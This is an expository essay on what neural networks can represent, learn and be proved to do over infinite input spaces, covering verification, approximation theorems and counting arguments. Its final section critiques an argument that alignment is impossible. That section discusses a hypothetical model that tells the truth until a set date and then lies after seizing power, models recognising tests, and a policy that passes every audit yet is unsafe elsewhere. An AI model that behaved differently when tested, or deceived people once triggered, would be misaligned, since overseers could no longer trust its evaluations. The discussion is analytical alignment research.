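# What neural networks can represent, learn and be proved to do over infinite input spaces

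## What a claim about all inputs means

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. It takes an input such as an image or a piece of text, written as numbers, and computes an output through repeated weighted sums and simple nonlinear steps. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs on a finite collection of examples are close to the desired ones. After training, the weights stay fixed, so the network is an ordinary function. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) writes it as f(x; θ), a map from lists of n real numbers to lists of m real numbers, where θ stands for the constant weights. This description also covers chatbots that pick their words partly at random, because the function returns a probability for each possible next word and the random draw happens afterwards.

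Developers can test a neural network on only finitely many inputs, but people who depend on it often want a statement about every input it could receive. Learning theorists, complexity theorists and engineers who write verification software all make statements of roughly this kind, but they mean quite different things by them.

### Which inputs, and which outputs

The input domain of a claim is the set of inputs that the claim covers. For example, a language model is a network that reads a string of tokens (words or fragments of words) and returns probabilities for the next one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens per string, it has slightly more than 10^5000 possible inputs. This domain is far too large for anyone to go through every input, but it is finite, so a program that did so would eventually stop.

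Without the length limit, the domain becomes countably infinite, which means one can arrange its members in an endless list where each has a numbered place. The list can start with all strings of one token, in some fixed order, followed by all strings of two tokens, and so on. Any particular string then appears after finitely many steps.

Real-valued images, by contrast, cannot all be listed. Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, treat an image as n brightness values, each of which can be any real number from 0 to 1. The possible values of a single pixel are already uncountable, meaning that no list, even an infinite one, contains them all. Given any list of numbers between 0 and 1, we can construct a number that is missing from it by making the first decimal digit differ from the first digit of the first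 entry, the second from the second digit of the second entry, and so on (using only the digits 4 and 5, to avoid double notations such as 0.4999... and 0.5). Treating brightness as a real number is an idealisation, since a stored greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels has only about 10^1888 possible versions. Theorists mostly accept the idealisation because it lets them use geometry and calculus.

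Testing has similar limits for both kinds of infinity. A tester who works through a countable list will eventually reach any failing input, but passing every test so far never shows that the remaining inputs will pass. *Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) classes program testing as one-sided evidence for this reason. Much the same holds for a continuous function of real numbers. If its output exceeds some limit at one point, it also exceeds the limit at nearby points whose coordinates are fractions, and all such points can be listed. Testing them one by one would eventually find the violation, but testing alone could not show that there is none.

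Besides a domain, a claim needs a specification, which states formally which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines it as a pair of conditions, one on the input and one on the output. The network satisfies the specification if every input that meets the input condition produces an output that meets the output condition. A common example is local robustness, which requires the label of a chosen image to stay the same when each pixel value changes by at most a small amount ε. This covers uncountably many images, all in a small box around the chosen one. A network can satisfy this specification even if the original label is wrong.

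A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a specification for a given network and input domain. It is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it certifies every true one. Either is easy to achieve alone. A program that always replies "unknown" is sound, and one that certifies everything is complete. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines completeness more strictly, requiring a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time. Certificates from an unsound verifier are unreliable. An incomplete but sound verifier does less harm, because its mistakes are false alarms about networks that satisfy the specification, as *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) also notes.

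### Four questions

Suppose the specification names a target function g that the network should equal on every input. This raises at least four questions. When a question, written out in full, contains both "there exists" and "for every", their order matters.

| Question | Written out |
|---|---|
| Representation: could a network of this shape compute g? | There exists a setting of the weights such that, for every input x, the network returns g(x). |
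| Learning: can training find it? | There exists a training algorithm such that, for every g in the class, every distribution of inputs and every pair of tolerances ε and δ, there exists a number m of random examples from which the algorithm, with probability at least 1 − δ, produces a function that errs with probability at most ε on a fresh input. |
| Behaviour: does this network compute g? | For every input x, the network with its present weights returns g(x). |
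| Proof: can anyone show that it does? | There exists a finite proof of the statement "for every input x, the network with its present weights returns g(x)". |

The representation and learning lines follow Zhao, who assumes a countable set of inputs. On an uncountable domain, the representation line is unchanged, but the learning line needs a technical condition to ensure that the probabilities exist. For behaviour, *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses the same form with an arbitrary property in place of equality with g.

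Swapping the order of "for every" and "there exists" can make a claim trivial. "For every input there exists a setting of the weights that gives the right output" is true of almost any network, since one can adjust the constant added at the last step to produce any single value. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-made constructions for transformers (the design behind current language models), contains a subtler case. Some of its constructions show that for every maximum length N there exists a transformer that works on all strings up to that length. The weights may change with N, so this is a weaker result than one transformer that works on strings of every length, although both statements cover infinitely many strings.

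The learning line has only an error probability, with no "for every input". A low average error can hide a much larger error on some inputs. For example, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, trained a network on 1,000 samples of a wavy function of one variable. The average error was 0.0028, but the largest was 0.19, nearly seventy times as much.

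Some of the four imply others. A valid proof that this network computes g establishes that it does, and if it does, g is representable. Learning is not part of this chain, because a person can write down correct weights by hand without any training, and a well-defined function can be hard to learn. Zhao gives the example of the encryption standard AES. With the key fixed, a computer evaluates AES quickly, but under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient algorithm can learn it from pairs of inputs and outputs without the key.

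In the table, a claim about behaviour concerns one network. Some theorems make a claim for every allowed choice of weights as well as every input. For example, *Structure-Preserving Reconstruction of Convex Lipschitz Functionals on Hilbert Spaces from Finite Samples* (2026) proves that every network in a certain family is convex (its graph never bends downwards) and limited in steepness, whatever admissible values its parameters take. Such a guarantee is available before training starts and holds however the network is trained. However, it can only concern properties that all networks in the family share, including the badly trained ones.

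Other statements weaken "for every input" to "for a random input, with high probability". *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for proving things about physical systems from data, separates two probabilities that often appear together in such statements: the chance that a new input violates the specification, and the confidence that the sample behind the statement was not misleading. The survey warns that such guarantees cannot exclude rare violations, which may be critical. On an uncountable domain, violations can exist even when their probability is zero. For example, 0.3 is a possible input when a number is drawn uniformly from [0, 1], though the probability of drawing it is zero.

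### A network with two units

A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, returns the larger of zero and its input, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. Take the network

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5)

on the domain [0, 1]. Up to x = 0.5 the term ReLU(x − 0.5) is zero and f(x) = x. Beyond that point f(x) = x − 2(x − 0.5) = 1 − x. The graph is a tent with its top at 0.5.

Let the specification be 0 ≤ f(x) ≤ 0.5 for every x in [0, 1]. Three evaluations are enough to prove this: f(0) = 0, f(0.5) = 0.5 and f(1) = 0. f is a straight line between neighbouring points, so its values there stay between those at the two endpoints. The specification therefore holds at uncountably many points, and the proof uses no probability. The result depends on the domain, since the same bounds fail on [0, 2], where f(2) = −1.

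The same method works for functions other than the tent. A single ReLU unit is continuous and has two linear pieces, and *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains why a whole network of such units is also continuous and piecewise linear. More precisely, *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026) states that the input space divides into finitely many convex, flat-sided regions, and that on each of them the network computes a linear function plus a constant. On a bounded region, the output takes its extreme values at the corners, so finitely many evaluations are again enough to check any bound on the output there. Conversely, any continuous function with finitely many linear pieces can be computed exactly by a ReLU network. For functions of one variable, *The Transformer Cookbook* gives a construction in which a unit switches on at each kink and adds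 the change in slope. The tent's slope changes from 1 to −1, which gives the coefficient −2. Larger networks can have far too many pieces to check one at a time, so practical verifiers bound the output over many pieces together.

### From a grid of tests to a proof

If we don't know where the kinks are, we can use a limit on steepness instead. A number L bounds the steepness of a function if, for every pair of inputs, the outputs differ by at most L times the distance between the inputs. The smallest such L is the function's Lipschitz constant, which is 1 for the tent.

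We now test f at the 101 points 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. Every x in [0, 1] lies within 0.005 of one of them. The tested values run from 0 to 0.5, and f can go outside that range by at most 1 × 0.005 between tested points. Hence −0.005 ≤ f(x) ≤ 0.505 for every x in the domain. This is a universal guarantee, meaning a proved statement about every input, with a margin of 0.005. Samari and colleagues give the general rule that a limit holds everywhere if the worst tested value plus L times the largest distance from any input to its nearest tested point stays within that limit. Wu and colleagues used the same idea on image classifiers.

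Halving the spacing halves the margin, but no finite grid reduces it to zero. Because f reaches 0.5, this argument can't prove f ≤ 0.5. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026) states more generally that no finite grid is enough for this argument when the true worst value equals the limit. But a grid of 51 points, spaced 0.02 apart, is enough to prove the slightly weaker bound f ≤ 0.51.

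High dimension is a more serious problem. With a spacing of 0.01, one input variable requires 101 tests and two require 101². The 784 pixels of a 28 by 28 picture require more than 10^1571.

The proof remains valid if L is overestimated, though the margin widens, but not if L is underestimated. One common method, mentioned in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025), is to multiply the constants of the separate layers. For the tent this gives √2 × √5, about 3.16, and a margin of about 0.016 instead of 0.005. The exact constant is hard to get in general. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, prove that even for a simple kind of network with one hidden layer, deciding whether the constant reaches a given threshold is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Some researchers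 therefore design the network to keep the computed bound tight, as *Incremental stability in p=1 and p=∞* (2026) does through its choice of nonlinear steps. A function that jumps has no such constant, and networks with attention, the step in a transformer that combines information from different tokens, may lack one when their inputs are unbounded.

Both proofs about f used something besides the test values. To see that they had to, add a narrow spike to the tent:

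g(x) = f(x) + 500 [ReLU(x − 0.303) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.305) + ReLU(x − 0.307)]

The added part is zero except between 0.303 and 0.307, where it rises to 1 and falls back to zero. So g is a ReLU network with five units that agrees with f at all 101 grid points but reaches 1.305 at x = 0.305. Berner and colleagues observe that if nothing else is known about a function, it can take arbitrary values between the samples. Someone who has only the table of test results cannot tell f from g, but someone who has the weights can, either from the kinks or from the Lipschitz constant. That constant is 501 for g, which increases the margin on the same grid to 2.505.

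So an uncountable domain does not by itself rule out a proof. The tent is a counterexample to any argument based only on the number of inputs, such as the claim that unlimited prompts make guarantees about language models impossible. But a proof needs some fact about the function's structure, and for a large network that fact may be hard to establish.

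## How many functions a network can represent

ReLU networks can exactly represent any continuous function with finitely many linear pieces, such as the tent function. It is harder to determine whether networks can represent other functions, or what networks of a limited size can represent. The simplest approach is to compare the number of functions with the number of networks.

### Counting with infinite sets

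Two infinite sets have the same size if we can pair off their members with none left over on either side. Suppose we pair each real number r with a function f_r that assigns 0 or 1 to every real number. The function g(x) = 1 − f_x(x) also assigns 0 or 1 to every real number, but it differs from each f_r at the input r, so the pairing leaves it out. This is true of any such pairing, so there are more functions on the real line than real numbers.

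A network of a given shape is determined by its p real weights. There are no more lists of p real numbers than there are real numbers, because we can interleave the digits of several numbers to make one. For example, 0.1234... and 0.5678... become 0.15263748..., from which we can recover both. (Weights outside the interval from 0 to 1 must first be mapped into it.) There are only countably many network shapes, since a finite text can describe each one, and combining countably many sets of this size gives a set no larger than the real numbers. So there are no more networks than real numbers, and most functions on the real line have no network that computes them.

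There are only as many continuous functions as real numbers. Every real number is a limit of fractions, so the values of a continuous function at the fractions determine its values everywhere else. The fractions form a countable list, so a countable list of real numbers is enough to specify a continuous function. We can merge the digits of these numbers into a single real number by taking the first digit of the first number, then the second digit of the first and the first digit of the second, and so on. This shows that there are no more continuous functions than real numbers. There are no fewer either, since the constant functions alone match the real numbers one to one. Networks with real weights are also exactly as numerous as the real numbers.

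Counting therefore does not rule out any continuous function. The extra functions are discontinuous, and a ReLU network could not compute them anyway because it computes only continuous functions. But having as many networks as continuous functions does not mean that networks can represent every such function. No ReLU network computes x² on [0, 1] exactly, because the network's graph there consists of finitely many straight pieces, while the graph of x² is curved.

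### Counting with finite precision

Real hardware stores each weight in a fixed number of bits. A network with p weights of b bits has 2^(bp) possible settings, so it can represent at most 2^(bp) functions. The true number is usually smaller, because different settings can compute the same function, for instance when two hidden units trade places.

A yes/no function of 20 binary inputs gives one of two answers for each of 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible inputs, so there are 2^1,048,576 such functions. A network of a given shape with 1,000 16-bit weights can represent at most 2^16,000 of them, or one in 2^1,032,576. A network would need at least 65,536 such weights to have a different setting for each function.

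Using real-valued weights instead of rounded ones barely raises the number of functions a network can represent. *The Capacity of Feedforward Neural Networks* (Baldi and Vershynin, 2019) defines the capacity of a network shape as the base-2 logarithm of the number of different functions it can compute as its weights vary. The paper studies threshold units, which output 1 if a weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise, with weights of unlimited precision. The capacity is still finite when the inputs are binary, because most small changes to a weight don't change the output for any of the finitely many inputs. For a single threshold unit with n binary inputs, the capacity is between n(n − 1)/2 and n² bits. With n = 20, this is between 190 and 400 bits, compared with 1,048,576 bits for all yes/no functions of those inputs.

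For layers of n₁, n₂, ..., n_L units, where the first layer holds the inputs, their formula for the capacity is

C ≈ min(n₁) n₁n₂ + min(n₁, n₂) n₂n₃ + ... + min(n₁, ..., n_{L−1}) n_{L−1}n_L.

The two sides agree up to a constant factor, and the right-hand side is an upper bound. A network with 20 inputs, 50 hidden units and one output has 1,050 connections, and the formula gives 20 × 20 × 50 + 20 × 50 × 1 = 21,000 bits. So even with infinitely precise weights, the network can compute at most 2^21,000 functions, an exponent not much larger than the 16,000 in the 16-bit example. Each term contains a minimum because a narrow layer can pass on only a few different patterns, and wide layers after it cannot separate inputs that it has merged. Baldi and Vershynin also interpret the capacity as an upper limit on the number of bits that training can store in the network.

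A network with 2^n hidden threshold units can compute every yes/no function of n binary inputs, so size is the only limit in this finite setting. Each combination of inputs whose answer is yes gets its own hidden unit, which fires only for that combination, and the output unit fires if any hidden unit does. For 20 inputs, this construction takes up to 1,048,576 hidden units.

A network can have close to the maximum capacity and still be unable to compute an important function. There are 16 yes/no functions of two binary inputs, and a single threshold unit can compute 14 of them, so its capacity is about 3.8 bits out of 4. One of the two it cannot compute is XOR, which is yes when exactly one of the inputs is 1. The survey *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026) uses XOR as the classic example of what a single unit cannot do, since no straight line separates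 its yes inputs from its no inputs. Two hidden units are enough to compute it.

### Why missing almost every function matters little

The same counting argument applies to everything with a finite description. A computer program of 2,000 bytes has 16,000 bits, so programs of that length also can compute at most one in 2^1,032,576 of the yes/no functions on 20 binary inputs. A typical function on these inputs is a table of about a million random bits with no shorter description, and nobody is likely to want one. Any target that someone writes down has a finite description, and the counting argument gives no reason to think that networks can't represent those functions.

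In most applications a close approximation is also enough. A collection of functions is dense in a larger class if, for every target function in the class and every tolerance, some member of the collection is within that tolerance of the target. A countable collection can be dense in an uncountable class. For example, almost no real number is a fraction, but fractions come arbitrarily close to every real number, so engineers can use them in calculations.

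### The universal approximation theorem

Under the conditions of the universal approximation theorem, networks are dense in this sense among the continuous functions. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs K, and any tolerance ε > 0, there is a network with one hidden layer whose output is within ε of f(x) for every x in K.

Mukherjee and Talukdar trace the history of the universal approximation theorem. Cybenko proved it in 1989 for continuous sigmoidal units, whose output rises from 0 towards 1 as the input grows. Hornik and co-authors published a proof in the same year, and in 1991 Hornik extended the result to other bounded units. In 1993 Leshno and co-authors showed that all continuous units work except polynomials. Polynomials fail because the layer can't exceed the degree of its units. For example, if every hidden unit computes a polynomial of degree 3,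 the whole layer computes a polynomial of degree at most 3, however wide it is.

None of the conditions is idle:

- The target must be continuous. If f jumps from 0 to 1 at some point, any continuous network misses it by at least 1/2 somewhere near the jump.
- The domain must be bounded. On the whole real line, a ReLU network of one variable eventually becomes a straight line in each direction, so its largest distance from sin(x) is at least 1.
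- The tolerance must be positive, as the example of x² shows.
- The theorem puts no limit on the number of hidden units, which may grow as the tolerance shrinks.

In a simple case, the size of the network depends on how steep the function is and how closely it must be approximated. Mukherjee and Talukdar approximate a function f on [0, 1] with a staircase of step units, each of which switches on at one point and adds the rise of f since the previous step. If f has Lipschitz constant (greatest steepness) C, steps of width at most ε/C keep the staircase within ε of f. The staircase then uses C/ε units, rounded up. With ε = 0.01, it uses 100 units for the tent and 50,100 for the tent with the narrow spike, whose constant is 501.

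In d dimensions, one standard construction divides the domain into small cubes of side δ and uses on the order of (1/δ)^d units, but it controls only the average error. For a small picture with 784 pixels and δ = 0.01, it needs about 10^1568 units. Much the same growth makes it impractical to test a network on a grid of inputs. Some classes of functions need far fewer units. Barron showed in 1993 that if a certain measure of a function's oscillation is bounded, the root-mean-square error falls at least as fast as 1/√m for m hidden units. Halving this bound therefore requires four times as many units, in any dimension.

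The theorem guarantees that, for some choice of weights, the network satisfies the theorem's conclusion at every input in an uncountable domain. It gives no information about a network that someone has already trained.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. Some opponents reply that intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, and that by the theorem a large enough network can represent it. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem does not establish whether training finds the weights. They add that it applies to a fixed function on a bounded domain, whereas living beings and their surroundings have open, shifting domains, in which a stable target function may not exist.

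Landgrebe and Smith are right about the theorem, and the reply they criticise relies on it for more than it proves. However, the theorem's conclusion can still hold where the theorem does not apply. The function |x| on the whole real line has an unbounded domain, yet two units compute it exactly as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A fixed function can also sometimes handle a shifting target. If the right answer to the same input changes from year to year, no function of that input alone can always give it, but a function of the input and the date or preceding history might. For histories up to a fixed length, the theorem applies again if that function is continuous, but it does not provide a way to find the function from past data. Landgrebe and Smith accept that representational capacity is not the bottleneck, so the remaining dispute is about learning and specifying the target.

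### Functions that a given shape excludes

If we fix part of the network's shape in advance, some quite ordinary functions become unreachable, and we can name them.

In *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators*, Johnson (2018) proves a limit on networks with n ≥ 2 inputs and any number of hidden layers, each with at most n units. These networks cannot approximate a function to every tolerance if one of its level sets (the sets of inputs on which it takes one particular value) has a connected part that is bounded, such as a circle. For example, networks with two inputs and two units per layer cannot approximate x² + y² to every tolerance, however many layers they have. The theorem covers ReLU and sigmoidal units.

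The proof first considers units that never give the same output for two different inputs, and weights that keep different points apart. The layers before the last then bend and stretch the plane without merging any points. The last layer takes a weighted sum, and the points where this sum has a given value form a straight line. Within the bent copy of the plane, this line runs to the edge, so the corresponding curve in the original plane runs off to infinity and cannot close into a loop. ReLU units do merge points, but units that keep them apart can approximate ReLU as closely as we like, and Johnson shows that taking limits cannot create a bounded part.

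One more unit removes the obstacle in this example. The function ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) + ReLU(−x − y) needs a single layer of three units, and it equals 1 exactly on a closed six-sided loop around the origin. Johnson also notes that any function on a discrete set of points extends to a function on the whole space that satisfies his constraint. His theorem therefore rules out no finite table of examples, and the limit appears only when a claim covers the continuum of points between them.

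For functions of sets, the difference between countable and uncountable inputs decides the result. Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2019), in *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets*, study a common design for inputs without an order, such as the points of a 3D scan. The design, called Deep Sets, computes

f(X) = ρ(φ(x₁) + φ(x₂) + ... + φ(x_M)).

A first network φ turns each element into a list of N numbers, the design adds up these lists, and a second network ρ turns the sum into the output. The order of the elements does not affect the output because it does not change the sum.

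If the elements come from a countable collection, N = 1 is enough for every function. We can number the possible elements 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let φ send element number c to 4^(−c). The set containing elements 1 and 3 then has the sum 0.101 in base 4. The digits show which elements are present, so ρ can recover the set from the sum and return the function's value. But φ and ρ may have to be highly discontinuous. Wagstaff and colleagues prove that for some functions of sets of fractions, φ must be discontinuous at every fraction, which is impossible for a network with continuous units.

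With real-valued elements and continuous φ and ρ, a design that can represent every continuous function of sets of M elements needs N ≥ M, and N = M is sufficient. Representing the maximum alone already requires N ≥ M. If ρ can recover the largest element from the sum, then subtracting φ of that element leaves the sum for the other elements, from which ρ can recover the next largest, and so on. The sum therefore determines the whole set, which gives a continuous one-to-one map from M dimensions into N. A theorem of topology rules out such a map when N < M. Some functions, such as the mean, need a much smaller N.

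The maximum requires a large N only if the output must be exact. With N = 1, φ(x) = e^(tx) and ρ(s) = ln(s)/t, the output exceeds the true maximum by at most ln(M)/t, which we can make as small as we like by increasing t. Some other functions are hard even to approximate when N is too small. *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues, 2021) proves that if N is even one lower than necessary, there are piecewise linear functions for which the worst-case error is no better than that of a model that always outputs 0. These bounds are for sets whose elements are single numbers. For elements that are lists of D numbers, the survey *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025) reports a later result that an N polynomial in the set size and D is enough.

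In an experiment from the 2019 paper, networks of this design learned to estimate the median of a set. The error fell as N grew, then levelled off at a value of N that rose roughly in line with M but stayed below it. This does not conflict with the theorem, because the networks had learned to estimate the median of sets from the training distribution, not of every set. Given a different kind of set, with 200 ones and 300 zeros, a network with M = 500 and N = 100 returned 0.413, while the true median is 0.

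A third kind of limit concerns functions that ReLU networks of a fixed shape can approximate to any tolerance but never represent. A jump is one example if we measure the average error, because two ReLU units can form steeper and steeper ramps that approach it. If the largest error must shrink to zero, the networks cannot converge to a jump. Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender conjectured that, under this stricter measure, networks of a fixed shape can represent every function they converge to. They proved this for one hidden layer, but Martinet and Bungert (2026) disprove it for two in *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks*.

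Their networks have at least two inputs, four units in the first hidden layer and six in the second. Computing the target f requires the value of the coordinate x₂ in the second layer. A fifth unit in the first layer would supply it, but the four available units are all used to produce kinks along four vertical lines. Tilting these lines very slightly lets the same four units supply x₂ as well. To the right of the second kink, the units ReLU(x₁ − 1 + 2ηx₂) and ReLU(x₁ − 2 + ηx₂) differ by 1 + ηx₂, so the second layer can subtract 1, divide by the small number η and obtain x₂. The largest error of the resulting network is at most a constant times η, while some of its weights grow like 1/η. At η = 0 the lines are vertical again and the first layer's outputs no longer depend on x₂, so the second layer cannot recover it.

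To show that no other choice of weights works, Martinet and Bungert find twelve points in the plane where the kinks of f meet in a way that a single layer cannot produce. Each of these points must lie on a line where some first-layer unit switches on, and four lines can cover all twelve points only if all four are vertical. The first layer would then carry no information about x₂, on which f depends, so the network could not represent f however wide its second layer was.

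Unlike Johnson's exclusion, this one does not limit accuracy for a user who accepts some tolerance, but it does affect training. If the training objective compares both the values and the slopes of the network with those of f, it can get arbitrarily close to zero, but no weights make it exactly zero, and the weights grow without limit along any sequence that brings it toward zero. On a real machine, finite precision would eventually stop this growth. It is not yet known whether the same thing happens with more than two hidden layers or with a single input variable.

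### How depth adds linear pieces

Depth can make a function with very many pieces cheap to represent. Double the tent of the previous section so that it rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0:

T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5).

As x goes from 0 to 1, T(x) rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0, so the graph of T(T(x)) is two tents side by side, with four linear pieces. Each further application of T doubles the number of pieces, so k applications give a sawtooth with 2^k pieces, which a network can compute with 2k ReLU units. For k = 20, that is 1,048,576 pieces from 40 units. A function computed by a network with a single hidden layer has at most one kink per unit, so such a network needs at least 1,048,575 units to compute the same sawtooth.

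Telgarsky used this kind of construction in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015) to separate deep from shallow networks on finite sets of points. He later proved a similar result for approximation, in which the average error of shallower networks on a suitable sawtooth stays above a fixed amount unless they have exponentially many units. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that this does not show that practical tasks have such structure, or that training would find the compact deep version.

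The effect also depends on large weights. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) considers scaled tents aT with a at most 1/2. Applying such a tent repeatedly can only shrink it and adds no teeth. The tent f of the previous section is the case a = 1/2. It never rises above 0.5, and it returns inputs below 0.5 unchanged, so f(f(x)) = f(x). The sawtooth needs the full height of T, and its slope doubles with every layer, reaching 2^20 after 20 layers. The paper proves that the advantage of depth in this example disappears if we measure a network's size by a norm of its weights rather than by the number of units.

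Depth also does not increase the total number of functions a network can compute. Baldi and Vershynin conclude that, other things being equal, shallow networks compute more functions than deep ones, but the functions deep networks compute are more regular. The sawtooth fits this description because it repeats one small pattern many times.

Ordinary networks have far fewer pieces than the maximum. Hanin and Rolnick prove in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) that the number of pieces on an interval, averaged over random weights, is proportional to the number of units times the interval's length. This average does not grow exponentially with depth. Exponential growth requires very special weights, such as those of the sawtooth.

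*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) also counted pieces during training, for networks learning to classify MNIST handwritten digits. It counted the pieces in planes through the origin and two random training pictures. At the start of training, such a plane contained about N²/2 pieces for a network of N units, which would be about 5,000 pieces for 100 units. A program could check a bound on each of the 5,000 pieces, and the result would hold for the uncountably many pictures in the plane. But the plane is a tiny part of the 784-dimensional input space, which can contain far more pieces.

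## What follows when many functions fit the same data

A finite set of test results does not by itself determine what a function does on the remaining inputs. The philosopher Arvan (2025) concludes from this that nobody can reliably align language models, meaning make them behave in accordance with human values. His opinion article for Scientific American, *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, summarises a paper he published in the journal *AI & Society*. He presents the paper as a proof.

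### A model that is truthful until a set date

Arvan argues that a chatbot could have learned a practically infinite number of functions, because users can give it an "uncountably large" number of prompts and it can end up in uncountably many situations. Any test covers only a tiny part of those prompts and situations.

His main example compares two functions. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell humans the truth until the model gains power over humanity on January 1, 2026, and to lie from then on. Both fit all the data from before that date equally well. Arvan concludes that no research can establish which of the two a model has learned until it is too late. (The date has since passed, but any later date would do.)

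Even with no limit on length, the set of possible prompts is countably infinite, so "uncountably" is wrong here. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, there are about 10^5000 prompts. Adding situations does not change this, because a language model receives its situation as tokens, and two situations that produce the same tokens are the same input. The number of functions is also finite. Arvan puts the size of ChatGPT at about 1.75 trillion parameters. If each takes 16 bits, the weights have 2^(28 trillion) possible settings.

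The argument changes little if the set of possible prompts is finite rather than infinite. A computer that ran a billion billion prompts per second would need more than 10^4974 years to run them all. With fewer tests, a huge number of settings of the weights can fit the same results. A trillion yes/no tests can produce at most 2^(1 trillion) different sets of results, so at least one set is compatible with 2^(27 trillion) or more settings of the weights.

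The date is a bigger problem for Arvan's example. A network with fixed weights returns the same probabilities for the same tokens in any year. Its behaviour can change on a certain date only if something in the input indicates the date, such as a line at the top of the conversation or a mention of recent events. Testers can put a future date in the prompt and see the result today. So the two functions agree on all earlier data only if nobody has run such a test.

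Testers can imitate a trigger only if they think of it and can do so closely enough. Arvan points out that no test has given a model real power over humanity, for instance through control of critical infrastructure, and that models can recognise tests. A simulated power station may differ from a real one in some detail that appears in the model's input.

### Changing a network between the tests

The correct part of Arvan's argument is a simple theorem about test results. In the first section, a narrow spike made of three ReLU units changed the tent function without changing any of the 101 test results. The same method works for any finite set of tests and any number of input variables.

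Suppose a network has two inputs, x and y, and we have tested it at the four corners of a square: (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Let s = x + 2y. At the corners s equals 0, 1, 2 and 3, and at the centre of the square it equals 1.5. We now add

2 [ReLU(s − 1) − 2 ReLU(s − 1.5) + ReLU(s − 2)]

to the output. This term is zero whenever s is at most 1 or at least 2, so all four test results stay the same. At the centre it equals 1. Multiplying it by another number changes the output at the centre by that number instead, so infinitely many networks with real weights share the same test record.

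For any finite set of tested points and any untested point p, three units can change the network's output in a thin slab that contains p and none of the tested points. Constructing the slab requires a weighted sum of the inputs that has a different value at p than at every tested point. Almost any choice of coefficients works, because each tested point excludes only the choices on one flat surface through the origin (a line if there are two inputs, a plane if there are three), and finitely many such surfaces cannot fill the space of coefficients.

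*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) states a similar theorem about safety audits. For every finite set of tests, there is a policy (a function from inputs to outputs) that passes all of them and is catastrophically unsafe on some other input. This does not imply that most networks that pass the tests have such a flaw. The theorem assumes nothing about how a network was obtained, so it can't be used to estimate how often training produces a network with this flaw.

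The same reasoning applies to the laws of nature. Everything we have ever seen fall is consistent with gravity stopping next year, but few people worry that it will. A defender of Arvan could reply that simple laws have worked well in physics, while training may well produce complicated rules with unintended consequences. That may be so, but we need evidence about training to judge it.

### Reading the weights

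Developers also have the weights, which determine the output for every input. In the example of the square, the weights would reveal the three extra units.

Arvan extends his argument to interpretability research, the study of networks' internal workings. He writes that all the evidence in this field comes from a tiny subset of possible scenarios. This is true of studies that record a network's internal activity on selected inputs, but not of a proof from the weights, such as the one that bounded the tent function on a whole interval.

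Chip makers also cannot test every input. Two 64-bit numbers can form 2^128 pairs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10^22 years. In 1994 Intel recalled its Pentium processor because five entries missing from a lookup table made some divisions slightly wrong. A random division had roughly one chance in nine billion of exposing the mistake. Engineers now use formal verification to prove from the design that such a circuit divides correctly, so guarantees are possible even when tests leave a function underdetermined.

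A divider is much easier to prove correct than a language model, though, because it has a regular design and a specification that fits on one line. To prove that a language model tells the truth, someone would first have to define formally which outputs count as true for each of 10^5000 prompts. If the definition left out some kind of deception, a model could be proved to satisfy it and still deceive people in that way.

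The weights also don't settle how we should describe what the network has learned. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, discuss an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, in which a frog snaps at flies but also at other small black dots. Even if we knew how the frog responds to every possible stimulus, we might still disagree about whether it is aiming at flies or at black dots. Belrose and Pope think that this question has no precise answer and that what matters is whether a system behaves well in the situations it is likely to encounter. On their view, if two descriptions imply the same outputs on every input, choosing the wrong one can't harm us as long as the network doesn't change.

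Networks are often trained further, which changes the weights and so produces a different function, to which an old proof does not automatically apply. The setting can also change while the function stays the same. A command that deletes files is harmless in a simulation, but the same command in response to the same input does damage on a real server. A guarantee about the damage therefore requires a specification that includes the server.

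Arvan thinks we can get adequate behaviour from language models only the way we get it from people, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad behaviour. But to rely on deterrence, we have to predict how a model will respond to it in new situations. Our evidence for that is also finite, so if underdetermination rules out reliable alignment through training, it also rules out reliable deterrence.

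### Counting possible goals

Even if tests can't exclude a bad function, it might be unlikely. Some people have tried to judge how likely it is by comparing the number of bad functions that fit the training data with the number of good ones.

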